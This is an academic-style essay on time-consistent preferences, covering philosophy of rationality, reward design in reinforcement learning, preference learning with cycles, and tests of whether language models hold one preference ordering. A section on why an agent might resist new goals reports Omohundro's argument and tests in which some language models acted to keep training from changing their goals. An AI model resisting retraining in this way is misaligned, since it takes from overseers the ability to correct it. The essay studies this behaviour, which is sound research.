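Time consistency is harder to dismiss. Drouhin regards it as a criterion of rationality, provided the agent has learned nothing new. An agent that violates it can't rely on its own plans, and it may pay for exchanges that it would wish every day it had never made. Another reason to take time consistency seriously is that the person who fails to save for retirement prefers saving at nearly every moment, and her ranking changes only when an indulgence is imminent. Strotz was similarly inclined to trust people's decisions about how to spread their spending over future years, as long as those years did not start too soon.

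But if a person holds one preference on more days than another, that doesn't show that the second is mistaken. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict with oneself, though he thought a rational person should plan for it. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who own an estate. The oldest decides how to share out each year's income, and when he dies a year later, the next brother takes over. Each new head gives himself the most weight, so he overturns his predecessor's plans, but no brother contradicts himself.

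The philosopher Derek Parfit described a reversal of preference that most people find reasonable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the past day. Either you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or you will have nine hours tomorrow. Most people would prefer to have had the ten hours. Yet if asked the week before, they would presumably have chosen the shorter operation. Their ranking of the two operations has changed because the date of one has passed.

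A dealer can't exploit this change directly, because nobody can exchange yesterday's operation for tomorrow's. But Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that favouring the future can still make a life go worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their argument with Massimo, who can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he takes the long one, he will soon wish he still had a massage to look forward to. But if he keeps making the other choice to avoid that regret, he gets less of what he enjoys.

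In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects all fundamental requirements of consistency over time. On his view, the attitudes an agent ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes it has at other times. He also holds that an agent should treat its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times the same way it treats its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the traveller. But we only need to know each duplicate's evidence to work out what she ought to believe, so Hedden concludes that rationality can't depend on who is identical to whom. He also argues that what it is rational for an agent to think depends on its perspective, which consists of its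 present mental state.

Hedden limits the paper to beliefs. If the view also holds for preferences, the hyperbolic agent's orderings on day 0 and day 10 conflict only as two people's tastes might. His comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma fits this agent much better than it fits the dean's candidate, because the agent's two stages actually want different things and together produce a loss that both dislike. Hedden (2015), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, compares such losses to a tragedy whose hero can foresee that his own desires will ruin him. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses the time-slice view to doubt that rationality requires any consistency over time.

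The obvious objection to the time-slice view is that somebody whose attitudes changed constantly would be irrational. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without any new evidence. Hedden agrees that Frank is irrational, but says this is because the same evidence always supports the same belief, so consistency in beliefs over time needs no separate rule. This explanation works for tastes only if some preferences are uniquely rational. Hedden endorses a principle of uniqueness for preferences in his later book, but a Humean can't accept it. For a Humean who adopts the time-slice view, someone who wants $150 on day 0 and $100 on day 10 has made no mistake on either day.

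Long projects are a harder case for the time-slice view. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Hedden's *Reasons Without Persons* gives the example of earning a degree, which requires choosing a subject and sticking to it for some years. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of incomplete plans. Under this norm, a student who has decided to take a degree but hasn't chosen a subject should choose one. A defender of the time-slice view can reply that her earlier decision survives as a present intention, which gives her a reason to choose now. But this reply covers only intentions she still has. If she wakes up wanting to be a sailor and no longer intends to finish the degree, a defender of the view can't criticise her for abandoning the plan.

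Such a student may have good reason to regret the wasted fees, and if she expects to change her mind often, she should avoid projects that take years. This advice, much like Strotz's, is about managing changes of preference and doesn't show that the change itself is irrational. The sure-loss argument can't show that either without assuming that her preferences on different days ought to be consistent, which Hedden denies.

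## Agents trained on rewards and comparisons

The designers of an artificial agent have more influence over its future preferences than the student had over what she would want in a year, because they decide how to train it. In reinforcement learning, they choose the rewards, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In training on comparisons, people say which of two outputs they prefer, and the agent learns to produce the kind they prefer. The usual mathematics of both methods assumes a single preference ordering.

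### Reward and value

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the standard model of an agent's problem as a reward function, which gives the reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, usually with the reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor.

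In *a confusion about preference orderings*, an agent can reach C from A only by going through B. Suppose each step in A brings a reward of 1, each step in B brings 0, and each step in C brings 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in A for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Spending one step in B and the rest in C is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 27. So the agent enters B, although it ranks B below A by reward. Even one more step in A before leaving would lower the total to 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. An agent with a discount factor below one third would stay in A, because C's higher reward wouldn't make up for the step in B.

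The states therefore rank C, A, B by reward and C, B, A by value. Unlike reward, a state's value depends on what the agent can reach from it. If someone closed the path from B to C, the reward in B would still be 0, but the agent would no longer have a reason to go to B.

Ranking policies by total reward gives a complete and transitive ordering, because each policy has a single number, its expected total reward from the starting state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximising a total of this kind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting this hypothesis rules out goals for which some options cannot be compared.

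The ranking applies to policies, and an agent's choices between particular results can look quite different. For example, DReST's total reward ranks all policies, but the top-ranked policy chooses between short and long histories at random. A trained agent also does not always follow the ranking in its reward function. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has.

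### Goals that rewards cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action, not on how it got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with such rewards. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each kind, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

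One example requires an agent to choose different actions in two rooms. Suppose the agent visits the rooms in turn whatever it does, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Actions 1 and 2 contribute *L*₁ and *L*₂ to total reward in the left room, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ in the right room.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 on the left, action 2 on the right | Yes | *L*₁ + *R*₂ |
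| Action 2 on the left, action 1 on the right | Yes | *L*₂ + *R*₁ |
| Action 1 in both rooms | No | *L*₁ + *R*₁ |
| Action 2 in both rooms | No | *L*₂ + *R*₂ |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as the totals of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both of the others. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid is told to always move in one direction but may choose which. In both cases the designer can solve the problem by including the agent's previous action in the state description. This is the same remedy as describing the polite guest's apple by what was left in the basket.

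Rewards also cannot express a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, because no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. For much the same reason, no choice could reveal half of Maurice's preferences.

Similar examples are easy to find. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express all of the sets. They also proved that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need a different reward when the agent moves to a new environment.

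Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They start with a designer's preferences between gambles on finite histories. A Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy the four conditions for expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and one more, temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a single step and *h* the history that follows it. The five conditions together guarantee a utility function *u* such that

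*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. The added condition says that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(*t*). A shared first step can therefore shrink a preference, or remove it, but never reverse it. The task with two rooms breaks this rule. After action 1 on the left, the designer wants action 2 on the right, and after action 2 on the left, action 1 on the right.

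Without the fifth condition, the designer could still define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the whole history so far. But calculating that reward may require a complete record of the past, which neither a limited agent nor a limited observer can keep.

Goals can also fail the other conditions. Suppose a designer wants an electric taxi to carry as many passengers as possible while staying, on average, within an energy budget. She ranks every plan that meets the budget above every plan that doesn't, and ranks the plans within each group by passengers carried. Route A carries 5 passengers and uses exactly the budget. Route B carries 8 but exceeds the budget by 2 units, so she prefers A. Option C, waiting at the rank, carries nobody and uses 4 units less than the budget.

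Suppose the taxi tosses a coin to decide whether to take a given route or wait. If the route is A, it carries 2.5 passengers on average and saves 2 units. If it is B, the taxi carries 4 and saves 1, so the designer prefers the gamble with B. Her ranking of plans is complete and transitive, but it violates independence, so no Markov reward can represent it. A designer's preferences must therefore meet more conditions to be represented by a reward function than to form an ordering.

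Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it has to remember the first reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals of this kind, and goals that combine several objectives, in more detail.

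### Discounting in trained agents

Designers must also decide how an agent weighs rewards at different times. The standard choice is a constant discount factor, which makes plans time consistent. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that economists chose it because it was easy to work with, not because rationality requires it.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition for agents whose discounting may change with age. Let *d*(*k*, *t*) be the weight that an agent of age *k* gives to a reward on date *t*. The agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age *k*, there is a number α(*k*) such that

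*d*(*k*, *t*) = α(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every date *t* from *k* onwards.

As the agent ages, the weights on all the remaining dates must change in the same proportion. If the weights depend only on delay, the discount factor must be constant, as Strotz found. But an agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date equally and ignores all later rewards also satisfies the condition.

An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not always keep to its plans. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that counts only rewards from the present step and the next. It can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows with each step of waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At the first step, the agent plans to collect 2/3 at the next. When that step comes, the 3/4 is only one step away, so the agent puts off collecting again, and it goes on doing this forever without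 getting any reward.

For an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9, collecting at each of the first four steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so the agent collects at the third step and never changes its plan. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, but that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble because most games don't reward delay in this way. They also prove that nearly time-consistent discounting leads to only small losses, so rounding errors in a discount factor do little harm.

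An inconsistent agent can't always work out what it should do by predicting its own later choices, as the sophisticated agent did. The agent that sees only two steps has two stable plans for the growing reward. One is to collect at any odd-numbered step and wait at even-numbered ones, and the other is the reverse. Both are stable because the agent collects if it expects to wait at the next step, and waits if it expects to collect then.

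### Combining objectives with different discount factors

An agent can become time-inconsistent even if each of its objectives is time-consistent. Suppose one objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has a factor of 0.5, and the agent averages the two at every step. It chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.3 one step later.

| When the smaller reward is due | Average value of 1 | Average value of 1.3 a step later |
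|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 1.3 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.91 |
| In five steps | (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2 = 0.31 | 1.3 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶)/2 = 0.36 |

The patient objective always ranks the later reward of 1.3 higher, while the impatient one always ranks the earlier reward of 1 higher. Five steps before the smaller reward is due, the impatient objective has almost no weight, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is due, both objectives have full weight again, and the agent takes it.

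Pitis (2023) gives a similar example about work and play in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 per step, with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted totals for play and work gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. The agent therefore plays, intending to work from the next step on. But at the next step the totals are the same, so it plays again and ends up always playing, which is worth only 1.00.

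Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the conditions for expected utility, to be time consistent, and to rank two options equally whenever every objective does. Under mild technical conditions, the combined discount factor must then equal each objective's discount factor. So if the objectives' discount factors differ, no combination that ignores the past can meet all the requirements.

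The solution is to let the weights depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one step of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, whereas playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It stores only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

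However, the preferences at the first step then control everything that follows. Pitis imagines a household robot that serves a married couple, one of whom is less patient than the other. With these weights, the less patient partner's wishes would gradually stop counting, even if that partner stayed just as impatient. Pitis therefore also suggests letting the weights drift back towards the couple's current ones, which would make the robot slightly inconsistent over time but more responsive to the couple. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether an earlier plan should bind later preferences, which McClennen and Hedden disagree about.

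### Why an agent might resist new goals

Designers may want to change an agent's preferences after training. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent will generally resist such a change because it judges the consequences by its present preferences. Suppose the agent in A learns that, before it moves, its designers will swap the rewards for A and C. After the swap it would stay in A for good. Staying would be worth 30 under the new rewards but only 10 under the present ones, compared with 27 if nobody interfered. The agent would therefore see preventing the change as worthwhile if it gave up less than 17 to do so.

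The same reasoning led the hyperbolic agent to pay to give up its right to early payment. An agent that foresees the change and cares about results the change would affect therefore has a reason to resist, even if it has no desire to survive and no special attachment to its goals.

But not every agent meets this description. The woman who wants tomorrow's fruit to suit tomorrow's taste would not pay to keep her taste from changing. An agent that also wants to satisfy whatever reward function it has at the time would count the swap as an improvement from 27 to 30. Such an agent might be hard to control in another way, since it would also welcome a change to rewards that were easier to earn. An agent also has no reason to resist the change if it gives no weight to anything afterwards, or if it ranks following its designers' wishes above the rewards at stake. In contrived tests, some language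 models have acted to keep training from changing their goals, but this behaviour varies widely with the model and the details of the test.

### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to write a reward function for good answers, so developers of language models often ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

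The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two responses have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the top response beats the middle one 73 per cent of the time, the middle one beats the bottom one equally often, and the top one beats the bottom one 88 per cent of the time. One response beats another more than half the time exactly when its score is higher, so the model cannot represent a cycle.

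People's comparisons of responses may contain a cycle. Suppose people choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the data include equally many comparisons of each pair, the reward model that fits best gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts that each response wins half the time, as if the three were tied. The people who made the comparisons need not have cyclic preferences, since combining the judgements of people with different orderings can produce a Condorcet cycle.

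*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the General Preference Model of 2025, which allows preferences to form cycles. That model represents each response by a list of numbers, **v**, and uses a matrix **W** to calculate from two responses' lists how strongly one beats the other. **W** is chosen so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result.

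In two dimensions, with every list scaled to length 1, the responses are points on a circle. Each response beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced responses therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and with the simplest choice of **W**, each beats the next about 70 per cent of the time.

No fourth response on the circle can beat all three, because three evenly spaced points never fit within half a turn. Adding dimensions makes such a response possible in this case. But Huang and colleagues prove that, however many dimensions the model has, there are some cycles for which no response can beat every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to their own model.

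strength of *y* over *y*′ = [*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)] + **v**(*y*)ᵀ**Wv**(*y*′)

The first part is transitive and the second can be cyclic. If the fourth response scores 2 and the others score 0, it beats each of them at least 73 per cent of the time, because the cyclic part can reduce its lead by at most 1.

Huang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. It learned to pick the best response faster than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. They then trained all three kinds of model on real comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to tell good responses from bad ones.

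| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Combined model | Gain over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% | 1.23 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% | 0.85 points |

These gains are small and do not show that human preferences are cyclic. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the good response from among bad ones, which has little to do with cycles, and a model with more numbers per response might do better for other reasons. The two parts of the model are also less separate than the theory requires. The cyclic part contains no transitive ranking only if the lists **v** average to zero, but for one of the trained models the averages were 0.13 and −0.51. The theory also relies on every list having length 1, but removing that rule from one version of the Llama model raised the score from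 70.67 to 71.25 per cent.

### Choosing when comparisons cycle

If the comparisons form a cycle, no response in the cycle is best, so an agent can't simply be trained to produce the best one. Several recent training methods instead use a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. These methods look for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent.

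In rock-paper-scissors with 70 per cent winning chances, no single response is safe, but a random mixture is.

| Policy | Wins against rock | Wins against paper | Wins against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 50% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| A third of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No policy can guarantee more than 50 per cent, because it might face a copy of itself. The equal mixture is the only policy that guarantees 50 per cent. If a fourth response beats the other three, the best policy is to produce it every time, so randomising is necessary only when every response loses to at least one other.

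Huang and colleagues train a language model towards such a mixture by repeatedly comparing its responses. They give extra weight to the transitive part of their preference model in early rounds and let the cyclic part count for more later. They prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the best mixture, although the latest policy alone might keep circling from rock to paper to scissors. When they used Gemma-2B-it to judge preferences during training, the resulting language model won 46.8 per cent of its comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9 per cent for one trained with Bradley–Terry scores. Another language model judged those comparisons, so the result is at best indirect evidence about what people prefer.

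An agent that follows the best mixture doesn't behave like one with a preference ordering. Suppose rock beats scissors 70 per cent of the time, while paper beats rock 60 per cent of the time and scissors beats paper 60 per cent of the time. The best mixture is then a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. If rock improves and beats scissors 90 per cent of the time, the agent chooses rock less often, about 17 per cent of the time, and paper more often, about 67 per cent, because paper still beats the stronger rock.

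The agent's choices also depend on the menu. It may choose rock when all three responses are available, but without scissors it always chooses paper, because paper beats rock. This violates alpha. No ordering of the three responses fits these choices, even though choosing this way is the safest way to satisfy the comparisons the agent learned from.

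## Tests of whether language models have one ordering

Developers who use Bradley–Terry scores train a language model to follow a single ordering of responses. The finished model may not follow it, though, and people ask the model about many things that nobody compared during training. Researchers have therefore begun to test language models much as psychologists test volunteers, by asking them to choose and checking whether their choices are consistent.

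### Asking a model to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a method that several later studies adapted. They described two outcomes, A and B, to a model, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with a single letter. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and draws one at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore put each question to the model ten times and recorded how often it chose each outcome. They also swapped the two outcomes and asked again, because models often favour a particular answer letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

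If a model answers "A" all twenty times, and each outcome is labelled "A" in half the trials, it has chosen each outcome ten times. Mazeika and colleagues count such a model as indifferent. They found that utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted a model's other choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging, which supports reading an even split as indifference. But an even split could also come from a preferential gap, which the small-improvement test could detect.

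Mazeika and colleagues instead use decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although completeness allows indifference, and they report that larger models are more decisive.

Researchers test transitivity by counting cycles. Three options form three pairs, and a model can choose either option in each pair, so there are eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles. A model that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, and researchers have to compare any measured rate with that figure.

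### Cycles and fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. Eighteen were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained model for others to run, and five were proprietary. The models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Larger models produced fewer preference cycles, and in the largest the rate fell below 1 per cent.

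Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them. To place all the outcomes on one scale, they used a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random number that varies around a mean μ(*x*) with standard deviation σ(*x*). The agent draws a utility for each outcome and chooses the one with the higher draw. If the draws are independent and follow the normal distribution, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

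Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)]/√[σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²])

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, for example, the agent chooses the first outcome 76 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but gives each option only one number, so it can't make the agent more erratic about some options than about others.

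In Thurstone's model, one outcome beats another more than half the time exactly when its mean utility is higher. The means therefore form a single ordering, which researchers can test by checking how well it predicts choices they left out when fitting it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the ordering predicted these choices more accurately for larger language models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, placed them after long extracts from software projects, or changed the labels.

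Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in language models.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that one ordering describes most of these answers, but the test was not hard. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often be far apart in value, and ranking a kayak above an asteroid strike takes little consistency. Choices between options of the same kind are a harder test.

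### Money now or later

The same researchers tested how models discount the future. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which the model would choose each option half the time.

An agent that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,100 in a month would want $1,210 to wait two months and more than $300,000 to wait five years if its discount rate is constant. If it discounts hyperbolically, it would want $1,200 for two months and $7,000 for five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant rate poorly. Among the models that gave consistent curves, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

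These questions test only stationarity, which poorly predicted whether Halevy's students later changed their minds. Stationarity is a better guide to a language model's later choices. If the model's trained parameters stay fixed and each question mentions only delays from the present, it will answer next month as it does today, so it satisfies time invariance. If it isn't stationary, it therefore can't be time consistent either. A model with GPT-4o's curve should reverse some of its choices as a payment approaches, unless the prompt includes its earlier choice or something else that changes its answer.

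Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to disfavor reversals of strong preferences more. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will judge a change of goals by their present goals, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

### Choosing a portfolio

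Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave models the narrower task of choosing between investment portfolios described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They tested seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, along with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve had to answer without reasoning first. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers.

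Every model passed the simplest check, favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. The table gives six models' scores on three other checks, each with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
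| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The transitivity score covers only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The third choice then either completes the ordering or closes a cycle, so random choices would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score of the twelve models, closing a cycle in about one scored triple in seven. The other eleven scored at least 0.957.

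When the two portfolios were identical, most models almost always picked the same label. This does no harm here, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but it shows that position can decide a choice between nearly equal options. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by averaging over both orders before they scored transitivity. The high scores therefore describe an average, while a user who asks only once gets an answer that includes the effect of position.

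The last column measures how much the odds of choosing one portfolio over another change when the menu gains a third that is worse than both in return and risk. If the odds change by a factor of *r*, the score for that comparison is 2/(1 + *r*). Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15, and Llama's 0.920 to a change of about 17 per cent.

Such a change need not violate alpha, the condition that links choices from larger and smaller menus. If the odds in favour of one portfolio fall from 150:1 to 10:1, it is still the favourite. Only a change of favourite would conflict with a single ordering of the portfolios, and Buchanan and Foster expect the favourite to change mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

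The stability score may also understate the stability of decisive models, because they start from larger odds. Buchanan and Foster estimate how strongly a given difference in value affects each model's odds, and the estimate for Gemma 4 is about forty times that for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the seven open-weight models, stability scores fall as this estimate rises, with Gemma 2 the only exception.

A single formula fitted the open-weight models' choices well. It values a portfolio with expected return *m* and standard deviation *s* at

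*m* − β(*s*² + *m*²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. By these estimates, Qwen values them at 4.6 and 6.9 and takes the risky one, while Ministral values them at 3.6 and −1.4 and takes the safe one. Each model can have a consistent ordering while the two disagree about what an investor should buy.

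### Spending a budget

Economists test whether an agent's choices fit a single ordering by giving it budgets to spend. The agent sees the prices of several goods and spends a fixed sum. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it ranks the first at least as high as the second. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this test to evaluate language models without needing to know which answers are right.

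The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), like Richter's congruence axiom, applies to chains of such choices. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, it must never buy *y* when *x* costs less. An agent that always wants more would do better to buy *x* and spend the money left over on something extra.

A shopper who buys apples and pears on two days can violate the axiom.

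| Price of an apple and of a pear | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 apples and 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 apples and 2 pears | 10 | 8 |

On each day, the shopper rejects a cheaper bundle that it buys at a higher price on the other day. A trader could exploit this by buying each bundle at its lower price of 8 and selling it to the shopper at its higher price of 10, for a total profit of 4.

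The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent, and the index is the highest *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP. Here each rejected bundle costs 80 per cent of what the shopper spent. Below *e* = 0.8, neither choice reveals a preference and the conflict disappears, so the index is 0.8.

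Afriat's theorem states that choices from a finite set of budgets satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced them. Unlike the theorem about alpha and beta, it doesn't require choices from every possible menu.

In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the model's average efficiency was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. However, the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and such tests can be easy to pass.

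The shopper's two budgets show how easy it can be to pass such a test by chance. A random shopper picks the number of apples at random on the first day and the number of pears at random on the second, and spends the rest of its 10 on the other good. It violates the test only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on the first day and fewer than 3⅓ pears on the second. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and the shopper passes the other eight. More budgets would make it much likelier to fail. Chen and colleagues showed that their own test was demanding enough for their purposes, but Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to reveal more.

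Andrews also summarises later work. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made it violate GARP considerably more. Seror extended the test to moral choices and found that models differed. In 2026, Tak and colleagues tested the conditions for expected utility and found widespread violations, but far fewer in models that reasoned longer before answering. The models Buchanan and Foster tested could not reason before answering, so their scores may understate what the same models can do.

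### Uneven noise

A model's choices can contain almost no cycles and still violate a stricter form of transitivity. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which concerns only which option in each pair is chosen more often. Strong stochastic transitivity also concerns how often it is chosen. It requires that if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it chooses A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

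If an agent has one ordering and its choices are equally noisy for every option, it satisfies the strong form, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. If the noise is uneven, the strong form can fail. The first two rows of the table use Thurstone's model with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The standard deviations are all 1 in the first row, and 10, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. The third row lists choices that form a cycle.

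| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, equal noise | 76% | 76% | 92% | Holds | Holds |
| One ordering, uneven noise | 54% | Almost 100% | 58% | Holds | Fails |
| Majority cycle | 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails |

In the second row, A's utility varies so much that its higher mean has little effect on the choice between A and C. The agent chooses A over C only 58 per cent of the time, although it almost always chooses B over C. The majority choices don't form a cycle, and the mean utilities still rank the options A, B, C. An agent like this could violate the strong form in many triples without ever producing a majority cycle.

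No single ordering fits the third row, however uneven the noise, because the means would have to form a cycle. An agent that changes its ordering could produce these choices, as the academic with three meeting places did, but it could not produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceeded two thirds.

An agent would also choose with the frequencies in the second row if it used the ordering A, B, C 54 per cent of the time, B, A, C 4 per cent and B, C, A 42 per cent. The frequencies alone therefore can't show whether an agent has one ordering and is very uncertain about A, or switches between three orderings.

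### One ordering or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that language models switch between orderings. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared items in four sets of fifty, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They were asked about every pair within each set, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

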